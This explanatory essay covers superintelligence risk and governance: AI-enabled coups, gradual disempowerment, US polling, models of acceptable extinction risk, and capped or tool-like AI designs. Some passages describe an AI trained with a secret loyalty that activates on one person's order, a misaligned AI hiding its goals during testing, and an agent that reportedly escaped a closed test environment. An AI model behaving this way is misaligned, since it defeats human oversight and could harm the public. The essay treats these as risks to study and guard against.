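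People's ability to refuse orders is a strong restraint on a plot that needs many of them. If a plot depends on ten commanders and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Ten thousand copies of one AI have the same training, so they will probably all obey or all refuse. Better alignment makes obedience more likely, so progress against rogue AI could make it easier to carry out a plot with obedient AI.

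Workers restrain rulers too, since they can strike and their taxes pay for the state. 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* argues that democracies could flourish after the Industrial Revolution because countries needed educated citizens to stay competitive, and that general AI may reverse this. The Soviet Union is a partial counterexample, since it educated its workers and stayed a dictatorship for decades, though its leaders still needed those workers.

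Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a short version of the report, lists three ways a coup could happen. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI system, or a few people could keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves. To create a secret loyalty, for example, an engineer might train an army's AI to serve the defence ministry until one particular person gives an order. Until then, the ministry would think it had an obedient system.

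The people most likely to use an obedient superintelligence to seize power are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. In a CBS News (2026) poll of Americans on 13–15 May, 78% thought AI companies and developers were trying to give themselves more power, though 71% also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances.

The same thing could happen between countries if the dominance doctrine is right about the first one to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports two reasons to doubt the doctrine. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence, and others expect spying to make any lead short-lived.

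### Sharing the systems, or owning them publicly

The usual reply is to spread the technology widely. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their best systems with several parties and to check those systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one company supplied the army's AI and another the police's, a plotter would have to corrupt both. This is more cautious than Zuckerberg's plan to give everyone a superintelligence. It would let a parliament, a court and a rival company check a president without giving every terrorist the same help.

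Developers could also train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as the KGB unit refused them. Such a system would no longer be simply obedient. Someone would also have to decide which orders it treats as unlawful, and that person might be the president it is supposed to restrain.

Both remedies seem sensible, but the people with the most power have to adopt them while they still have an advantage to give up. Would-be plotters also have a practical reason to hesitate. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* observes that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI to do it and can't easily use people to check on it. If the AI were less aligned than the plotter believed, it could take the country for itself.

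Another response is public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving the public half of the largest American AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* (Cervantes, 2026) quotes his complaint that a few "Big Tech oligarchs" are deciding the technology's future "with no democratic input". The plan would spread the profits, but it could make a coup easier if the president controlled the fund's shareholder votes, because heads of state are among the people most likely to attempt one. An independent board would reduce that risk but give voters less direct influence.

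### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their societies without a coup or an AI rebellion. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because of laws and votes, but also because they can't work without human labour, attention and support. AI could gradually end that dependence.

A supermarket chain might replace its drivers with AI, then its buyers, then its managers, because its competitors have done so and charge less. No one there wants to weaken humanity. But people who lose their wages also lose influence as customers, even if they don't get poorer. Suppose households do 60% of an economy's spending. If their spending stays the same while all other spending grows tenfold, their share falls to 60 / (60 + 400), or 13%. A power station may then earn more from a data centre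 than from a town, so companies will plan for the data centre's needs.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A song or a political idea used to spread only if people chose to repeat it, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out. AI systems can write and spread such material themselves. Someone who gets news, advice and company from AI may also hear much less from other people. If machines produced most of a culture, it could drift towards whatever holds attention best, even if every machine followed its instructions.

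Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which is one reason they build schools and listen to complaints. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the state's work, a government would lose little by neglecting its citizens. Some oil states are a partial precedent, since they get most of their revenue from oil, tax their people lightly and give them little say in government. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

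Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies that hold most of the money can pay for lobbying and persuasive media, and the resulting laws let them replace more people. OpenAI has made the related claim that even perfectly aligned AI could escape human control.

In some respects, people's use of AI has already gone beyond what they want. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, says people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Employees who use AI because their firm expects it have not entirely chosen to do so. But the survey also suggests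 that people distinguish between using AI as a tool and letting it make decisions.

The example of retired people is a good reason to doubt the argument. They do no paid work, yet in many democracies they have secure incomes and considerable political influence, because they vote and the law protects their pensions. A population made redundant by AI could keep the same rights. The comparison is imperfect, since workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one, and the owners of AI companies would have no such expectation.

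A public fund that paid everyone a share of AI profits would help, but its payments would depend on politics. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it roughly in half to help close a budget gap, even though Alaskans could vote and the state still needed their work. People who wanted a lasting right to AI's profits would be wise to get strong legal protection for it before their labour lost its value.

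An obedient superintelligence could also warn people about the drift and suggest remedies. A society with such an adviser would probably see a problem that researchers had already described in 2025. But good advice doesn't help a company that will go bankrupt if it is the only one to keep its human staff, so governments would have to set the rules for all companies at once.

### What would people do all day?

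Even people who stayed rich, safe and free might find that nothing they did made any difference. Teslo (2026) argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that fears about AI are really about losing agency and purpose, so medical breakthroughs won't relieve them.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is the fullest reply, and it starts by making the problem harder. Bostrom imagines a "solved world" where people would lose most jobs and also most of their ordinary reasons for making an effort, even at hobbies, exercise and bringing up children. A drug keeps them fit without exercise, a machine knows better than they do what they would enjoy, and a robot is a more patient parent.

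Bostrom answers that many parts of a good life would survive. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now, and have richer experiences of beauty and understanding. They could do things for their own sake, like a pianist who plays alone. They could set themselves artificial goals, like a climber who could take a helicopter to the summit but wants to get there on foot. Some purposes also come from other people and from tradition. If a child wants her grandmother to read her a bedtime story, a machine is no substitute, even if it reads better.

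This last kind of purpose seems the most secure, and it matches what some voters say they want. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April. Nearly 1,000 of them wrote about how people should earn a living and feel a sense of purpose if AI kept doing more of the work. Many named human connection and care, and others skilled trades.

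Games and traditions would not replace all the purpose people get from work. A surgeon who keeps operating as a hobby, on patients whom a machine could treat more safely, has lost what made the work matter. But nobody thinks we should keep cancer to give oncologists worthwhile work. The loss of purpose is a real harm, but it is a weak reason to refuse cures or an end to poverty, and a better reason to go slowly enough for people to find out what they would miss.

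### Did anyone agree to this?

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," Lin said. Teslo doubts things will go as far as the companies predict, but thinks it is unfair to impose such a change on people who have no say.

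Nobody could opt out of a world run by superintelligence, and it might be impossible to reverse. Defenders of the companies can fairly point out that no one voted on electricity or the internet either, but people could live without electricity for a while if they disliked it, and countries could regulate the internet after it arrived. Defenders can also fairly point out that a delay would affect people who never agreed to it, including patients waiting for treatments. Elected governments could give consent, but only for their own citizens.

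Pollsters have asked Americans about superintelligence in several ways. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a later Bryson Gillette poll. *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"* (Kim, 2026) details CNN's poll, and *What the public really thinks about AI* quotes the Reuters/Ipsos result. Teslo's figures come from polling by Blue Rose Research. For comparison, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked a broader question about AI for several years.

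| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | August 2025 | AI will "put too many people out of work permanently" | 71% worried |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | How to develop AI that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 64% never, or only once it is shown to be safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
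| Pew | 22–28 June 2026; 3,488 adults | Feelings about "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| CNN/SSRS | 16–17 September 2026; 1,206 adults | AI possibly surpassing human intelligence | 88% concerned, 12% excited |
| Bryson Gillette | Late September 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed |
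| Blue Rose Research | Published 28 November 2026; just over 2,000 adults | Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% against |
| Blue Rose Research | Same poll | A world without work | 65% against, 20% in favour, 15% unsure |
| Blue Rose Research | Same poll | Pushing a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% would |

### How much weight can the polls bear?

Much of the gap between CNN's 88% and Pew's 52% may come from the answers people could choose from. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Among those who chose a side in Pew's poll, 85% were more concerned (52% out of 61%). The polls also asked about different things, so the comparison is only approximate, but CNN's 88% probably includes many people with mixed feelings.

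Small changes in a poll question can matter just as much for policy. Blue Rose found that a majority would stop AI by pushing an imaginary button, which requires no sacrifice. Two months earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. A government that read only one of these polls might choose the wrong policy.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) say in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the Future of Life Institute's 64%. The Reuters/Ipsos figure in the table, 71%, can't corroborate it, because people can fear for their jobs and still want superintelligence built.

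People can also support policies that conflict. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 52% of respondents who work in AI supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. Many respondents were probably forming an opinion on the spot, after reading a description that mentioned enormous benefits, extreme risks and a possible leap to superhuman AI within weeks. Sixty-seven percent thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and 65% thought the concentration of power was a good reason not to.

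In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology think tank ITIF makes a broader complaint about an earlier Blue Rose survey, in which 69% of respondents expected superintelligent AI to be mostly harmful. ITIF calls that question "a science-fiction hypothetical" and says the survey used leading questions to test messages for the Democratic Party. The criticism of leading questions is reasonable, but the remark about science fiction is less so. Several large companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, and voters can have a sensible opinion about a plan before anyone carries it out.

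Voters also have more immediate concerns than the distant future. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports a July survey of 1,000 registered voters, who were most worried about immediate risks to themselves and their families. In a January survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen more than any other. *AI Anxiety* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that by September nearly two-thirds of registered voters told CNN that AI and data centres would be important to their vote for Congress.

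Despite these problems, polls with different sponsors and questions keep finding more opposition than support. Sampling error in a poll of 1,000 people is only about three points either way, too little to explain a result of 58%. The companies therefore can't claim that the public has agreed to superintelligence, even though most Americans use chatbots. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) also favour slowing or stopping frontier development.

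The polls are much less useful for choosing between a ban, a pause and stricter rules, because few respondents had to consider the drawbacks of each. They also covered only the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's people. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting the ban it calls for. A poll about a hypothetical machine could hardly meet that condition. Meeting it would take something closer to a vote on a specific plan, after people had heard who would control the system and what they would get from it.

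## How much risk would be worth taking?

Suppose superintelligence would end most disease but had a 20% chance of killing everyone, roughly the mean estimate in the largest recent survey of AI researchers. Whether and when to launch it depends heavily on whose interests count. Someone who cares only about people alive today can reasonably accept a much higher risk than someone who also cares about everyone who might live later. Nick Bostrom has written a well-known paper from each point of view, and the two lead to very different advice.

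### Counting everyone who might ever live

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for speed. Our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion possible lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling them.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay only shortens a very long future, while extinction removes all of it. Suppose humanity's descendants could last a billion years. A delay of 10 million years would take away 1% of that time, and raising their chance of existing at all by one percentage point would gain about as much. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom says cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

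But waiting has its own risk, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares this background risk with the risk of launching, and finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a launch risk of a few percent. For example, suppose the launch risk starts at 20%, safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year, and other disasters have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. The best plan is then to wait about 29 years, until the launch risk is just under 1%, because after that each extra year adds more risk than the research removes.

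### Counting only people alive today

Many people doubt that a person who is never born has lost anything. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how our choices affect people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view has to balance speed against safety, because people alive today can benefit only if the technology arrives before they die.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out that balance for people now alive. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

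In his simplest case, the average person has about 40 years left. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk at that level permanently, people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). Let x be the chance that launching kills everyone. Launching at once raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

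Even a much smaller benefit would justify a large risk by this standard. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

### Why 97% doesn't mean launching now

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. People could also launch later, after more safety research. If the risk today is 20%, launching now gives each person an 80% chance of living to benefit. About 0.75% of people die each year, so after a year's wait that chance is 99.25% multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. The two options are equal if the risk has fallen to about 19.4%, so waiting a year improves a person's chance if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

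The same calculation works in lives. During a year's delay, 62 million people die. A launch would have an 80% chance of saving them and a 20% chance of killing everyone, so on average it would save about 50 million of them. Cutting the risk to 8.2 billion people by 0.6 percentage points would also save about 50 million lives on average.

Bostrom's model uses a much higher death rate of 2.5% a year (1/40). That rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but it greatly overstates deaths in the near future, because most people alive today are far from old age. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of eight months with a death rate of 2.5%, and about 11 years with a rate of 0.75%. Eleven years is slightly too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the right answer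 is much closer to 11 years than to eight months.

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying within a year should wait that year only if the delay cuts a 20% risk by at least four percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, a cut of 0.06 points is enough. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a society which gives extra weight to the worst off should launch sooner.

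### Discounting, quality of life and safety progress

Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions. The waiting times below come from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, and assume that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
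|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (only years of life count) | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count less (3% a year) | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting has a bigger effect than the table suggests. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts only about a twentieth as much as this year. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 undiscounted years and the 40 years about 18. A very long life therefore offers less to gain, and the break-even risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to about 44%.

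A better life after the launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point. However good that life would be, it is worth waiting for research that makes people more likely to get it. The last row reflects a common kind of caution. Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining life or die immediately, even though the average outcome is the same as not tossing.

The best wait before launch is longest when safety research is moderately fast. With a 50% risk today and no discounting, it is best to launch now if research removes 1% of the remaining risk a year. The best wait is 9.4 years at a rate of 10%, 3.9 years at 50% and about one year at 99%. Very slow research reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths during the wait, while very fast research soon removes most of the risk, so waiting longer gains little.

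Even at the best time to build superintelligence, the risk can be very high. Under all the assumptions in the table, if the risk today is 50%, the best choice is to wait 8.4 years, which still leaves about a 21% chance of killing everyone. Readers who find that unacceptable probably care about something besides the life expectancy of people now alive.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, research removes risk at 70% a year for the first four months or so, then at 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and roughly halves the risk. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in several scenarios he would speed up development to reach this period sooner.

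That advice assumes developers can study the finished system safely. If MIRI is right that a misaligned superintelligence would hide its goals, the months after it is built could be the most dangerous, and good test results might be little evidence of safety. The developers would also have to pause when launching was most profitable.

### Wealth or longer life?

Supporters of superintelligence also expect it to make people much richer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk that would justify in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), which he first released as a working paper in 2023. In his first model, AI raises the growth of consumption to 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a small risk of extinction. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as:

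δ × v ≤ g

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States, a typical estimate for the value of a year of life is $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If δ is 1%, the cost is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should use the AI. If δ is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should stop immediately.

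As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How quickly it rises depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. At γ = 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction however rich the person is. In that case, with δ at 1%, society should use AI for 40 years, by which time it would be 55 times richer and would have taken a total extinction risk of about one in three. At γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57% richer and would have taken a risk of about 4%.

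The results differ so much because satisfaction has a ceiling when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, if death counts as 0 and an average American life today as 6, even an infinitely rich life counts as only 7. Gambling a 6 to get a 7 makes sense only if the risk is below one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide roughly half of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to about 7%.

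Jones uses a second model to calculate the highest one-time risk worth taking, with and without longer lives:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. Jones assumes that the rate falls from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With future years discounted at 1%, the value of the future is proportional to 1/(discount rate + death rate), so it rises from 1/0.02 = 50 to 1/0.015 = 67. That would justify a risk of 25% even without any extra wealth. A longer life avoids the ceiling on the value of each year's spending because it adds years instead.

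The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mostly on longer life. Many economists think γ is above 1. Anyone who puts γ at 2 or more and accepts the researchers' mean risk estimate of 18% should refuse to launch superintelligence for wealth alone, but might accept the same risk for a cure for ageing.

### How good are the numbers?

Jones describes his extinction risks of 1% and 2% a year as "completely made up". Bostrom told readers on LessWrong that he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily and advised them not to focus too much on the exact figures. Expert estimates of the risk range from a few percent to more than 90%.

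The rate of safety progress is probably the hardest input to estimate, because nobody can measure how fast a risk is falling without knowing how large it is. It also has a large effect on how long to wait before launching. With a 50% risk today and a 3% discount rate, the best wait is 11 years if research removes 10% of the remaining risk a year and 29 years if it removes 1%. If research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

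Mistakes in the calculations can also change the answer. Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to include pauses in *'The AI Dilemma'*, then reported in August 2025 that an error in his code had affected the results. With the corrected code, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

Both economic models also assume that the benefits reach everyone. If superintelligence works but only one person in 100 can get the treatment for ageing, average life expectancy rises only from 40 years to about 54, and Bostrom's break-even risk falls from 97% to about 25%. Even that average is misleading, because the other 99 people would face the danger and gain nothing.

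These problems make the exact waiting times unreliable, but the models can still help identify which guesses matter most. Whether AI would greatly lengthen life, and for how many people, matters much more than whether it would make them ten or a thousand times richer.

### Who agreed to the operation?

Unlike a patient who chooses risky surgery, a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's life. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected on LessWrong that Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that people can study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide.

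This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result. Doctors may operate without consent on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, but not on a patient who is awake and refuses, even if surgery would raise the patient's life expectancy. Most Americans in recent polls oppose building superintelligence, so building it is closer to the second case.

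Some of the people with the most to gain don't want to take the risk either. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, criticises Bostrom's paper and calls faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Life expectancy also doesn't distinguish between everyone facing the same risk and some people dying so that others can live longer. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the simple model would score a plan that killed 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years the same as one that gave everyone a 3% chance of living that long. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people deliberately may be worse than allowing a dangerous technology. Jones raises a related doubt about his own model, which treats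 a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, because extinction would leave nobody to rebuild or have children.

### Giving future generations some weight

Bostrom says that his 2026 paper takes only one ethical point of view, which he wouldn't endorse as the whole truth. Its results change sharply if people now alive care even moderately about future generations. A LessWrong commenter ran Bostrom's model with a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, but assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. The wait before building superintelligence rose from eight months to 11 years. The sacrifice is modest, because people would still expect to live about 1,000 more years.

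The next table compares plans for that same case, including the earlier example in which everyone who might ever live counts.

| Whose interests count | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
| People now alive, with a death rate of 0.75% | About 11 years | 6% |
| People now alive, who give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations | 11 years | 6% |
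| Everyone who might ever live, with other extinction risks of 0.1% a year | About 29 years | 1% |

How much people care about the distant future is disputed. Bostrom points out that voters and governments spend far more on people alive today than on later generations. But people can care much less about their great-grandchildren than about themselves and still think it would be terrible if those great-grandchildren never existed. Even a little of this concern would justify waiting several years to build superintelligence.

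Jones's model seems to contradict this, because it compares using AI with never using it, and on that comparison giving the future more weight can make a larger risk acceptable. If AI brought infinite wealth and halved the death rate, the largest acceptable risk would rise above 90% with very low discounting, since every later generation would also live longer. But if people could launch a safer system 30 years later, nearly all those generations would live longer anyway, and the argument for the larger risk would disappear.

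### Does waiting keep the choice open?

People who wait can still launch later, but nobody can undo extinction. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay a powerful technology if some of its harms are irreversible. Waiting does irreversible harm too, because the people who die during the delay can't benefit from a later launch.

The value of waiting depends on what people can do with what they learn. Suppose two more years of research would reveal for certain whether a system is safe, and there is a 20% chance that it isn't. Launching now gives an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years of life. Waiting, then launching only if the system is safe, gives slightly less, about 1,113 years, because 1.5% of people die during the wait. But if developers could fix an unsafe system in another ten years, waiting would give about 1,360 years.

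The first comparison favours launching now only because 40 years of ordinary life is so little compared with 1,400. Someone who also cares about future generations would easily choose the two-year wait, because 1.5% of people would lose their chance of a longer life, but a 20% risk of losing all future generations would be removed.

A pause might also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who plans to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Each new group of leaders might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, so a temporary ban could become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI's abilities could jump suddenly when it ended, leaving less time to adapt. Allowing a launch once a system met an agreed safety standard would make a permanent ban less likely, but Bostrom thinks it would be hard to write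 a standard precise enough to work.

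## Could weaker, narrower or capped systems give the same benefits?

A new drug helps a patient just as much whether a superintelligence or a more limited system designed it. Some researchers therefore want to build powerful AI without the features they think would make it uncontrollable, such as long-term goals. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic want to keep making AI more capable, but with limits or pauses along the way.

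### Services and scientists

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that superhuman ability doesn't have to belong to a single machine with goals of its own. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do one kind of job within fixed limits on time and computing, then stop. One service might design a protein while another checks the design for toxicity. Other services would design, train and test new services, so the collection as a whole could take on any task an AGI could. AI would still speed up AI research, but no system would rebuild itself.

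A protein designer of this kind has little reason to resist a shutdown, because its job ends when it delivers the design. Big projects are harder to handle this way. A shipping company would need hundreds of services to work together for years, and a system that coordinates them, notices failures and makes new plans is hard to tell apart from an agent. Drexler answers that AI can propose plans while people choose among them. This keeps people in charge but slows the company down, because it has to wait for their decisions.

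Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would build the most capable system without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. The first produces theories that could explain the available data and gives each one a probability. The second answers questions by averaging over those theories. Bengio and his colleagues would train the system to explain what people write instead of imitating it. If a company's website says a drug is safe, the system should treat this as evidence about what the company wants people to believe, and estimate separately whether the drug is safe.

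Averaging matters most when one theory predicts a disaster. Suppose a theory with a 90% probability gives a new chemical a 0.1% chance of poisoning a river, and a theory with a 10% probability gives it a 30% chance. The average is about 3.1%, while a system that used only the most probable theory would report 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes serious harm, and block the action if that chance was above a limit people had set.

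A real system couldn't consider every possible theory, so it might miss the one that predicts a disaster. The design would also stop protecting people if its owners ran it in a loop, which would turn it into an agent.

### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre focuses on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is superhuman at its task but narrow, and it takes no actions. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. A system with all three properties could replace people in almost any role and could also act against them. Aguirre would therefore prevent the development of AGI as well as superintelligence, and keep AI as a human tool.

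Autonomy and generality are hard to measure, so Aguirre relies partly on a cap of 10^27 FLOP for training. That cap already looks too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The cap would not have stopped them. Aguirre also proposes strict legal liability for anyone who builds a system with all three properties, regardless of how much compute it took.

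Microsoft has a similar idea, which it calls "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the team Microsoft announced for it in November 2025, said it would "work for, in service of, people and humanity", as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. He wants superhuman systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, with limits on how independently they act. These are stated intentions, which Microsoft can change.

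Microsoft's medical work also shows how hard it is to do without a general-purpose model. In a 2025 test on difficult published cases, the company's diagnostic system was right about 85% of the time, compared with about 20% for doctors working without colleagues or reference books. The system's application was narrow, but it got its best results by having OpenAI's general-purpose model o3 play the parts of several doctors.

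### Why companies prefer agents

The usual objection to these designs is that users and competition favour agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that an agent saves its owner the work of carrying out advice, and that an AI which chooses its own experiments also learns faster.

The results of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI's model made progress on 372 mathematics problems, mostly from a single prompt each, and Bengio wants Scientist AI to do the same kind of task, answering well-posed questions. But the attack on HAWK and the search for new enzymes depended on agents that worked for hours, deciding what to try next as they went.

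Suppose people had approved one step for every ten minutes of an agent's work in the enzyme search, and each approval took a minute. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, so it would have needed 120,000 approvals, or 2,000 hours of human work. About 95 people could have done that within the original 21 hours. A rich company could afford this for an important project, but a rival could save money by skipping the approvals. The approvers would also probably stop reading carefully long before the end.

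More limited systems could provide many of the scientific benefits, but usually more slowly or at a higher price. They would be less useful for the robot factories and round-the-clock personal assistants that other supporters hope for. A single company that gave up agents would lose customers to those that kept them, so these designs need either a law or an agreement among the leading developers. The proposals OpenAI and Anthropic made in late 2026 are attempts at such rules, though both companies would keep building agents.

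### OpenAI's rising limit

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They describe human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits can rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a developer must show it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

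Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender that control. They also say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment.

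The statement leaves out what a regulator would need first: a figure for the first limit, who would check that companies comply, and what would happen to one that didn't. The education researcher Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares its title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a rule that nobody may proceed without proof of safety could be very strict, but it fairly describes what the statement would currently require.

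### Perplexity

The yardstick OpenAI suggests is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. An engineer runs the model on text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave every correct token a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been guessing among four equally likely tokens. If it gave every correct token a one-in-two chance, its perplexity is 2, so a lower score is better. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

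perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For example, a model that gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 also scores 4, because the probabilities multiply to 1/16 and the square root of 16 is 4. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order on the same tokens.

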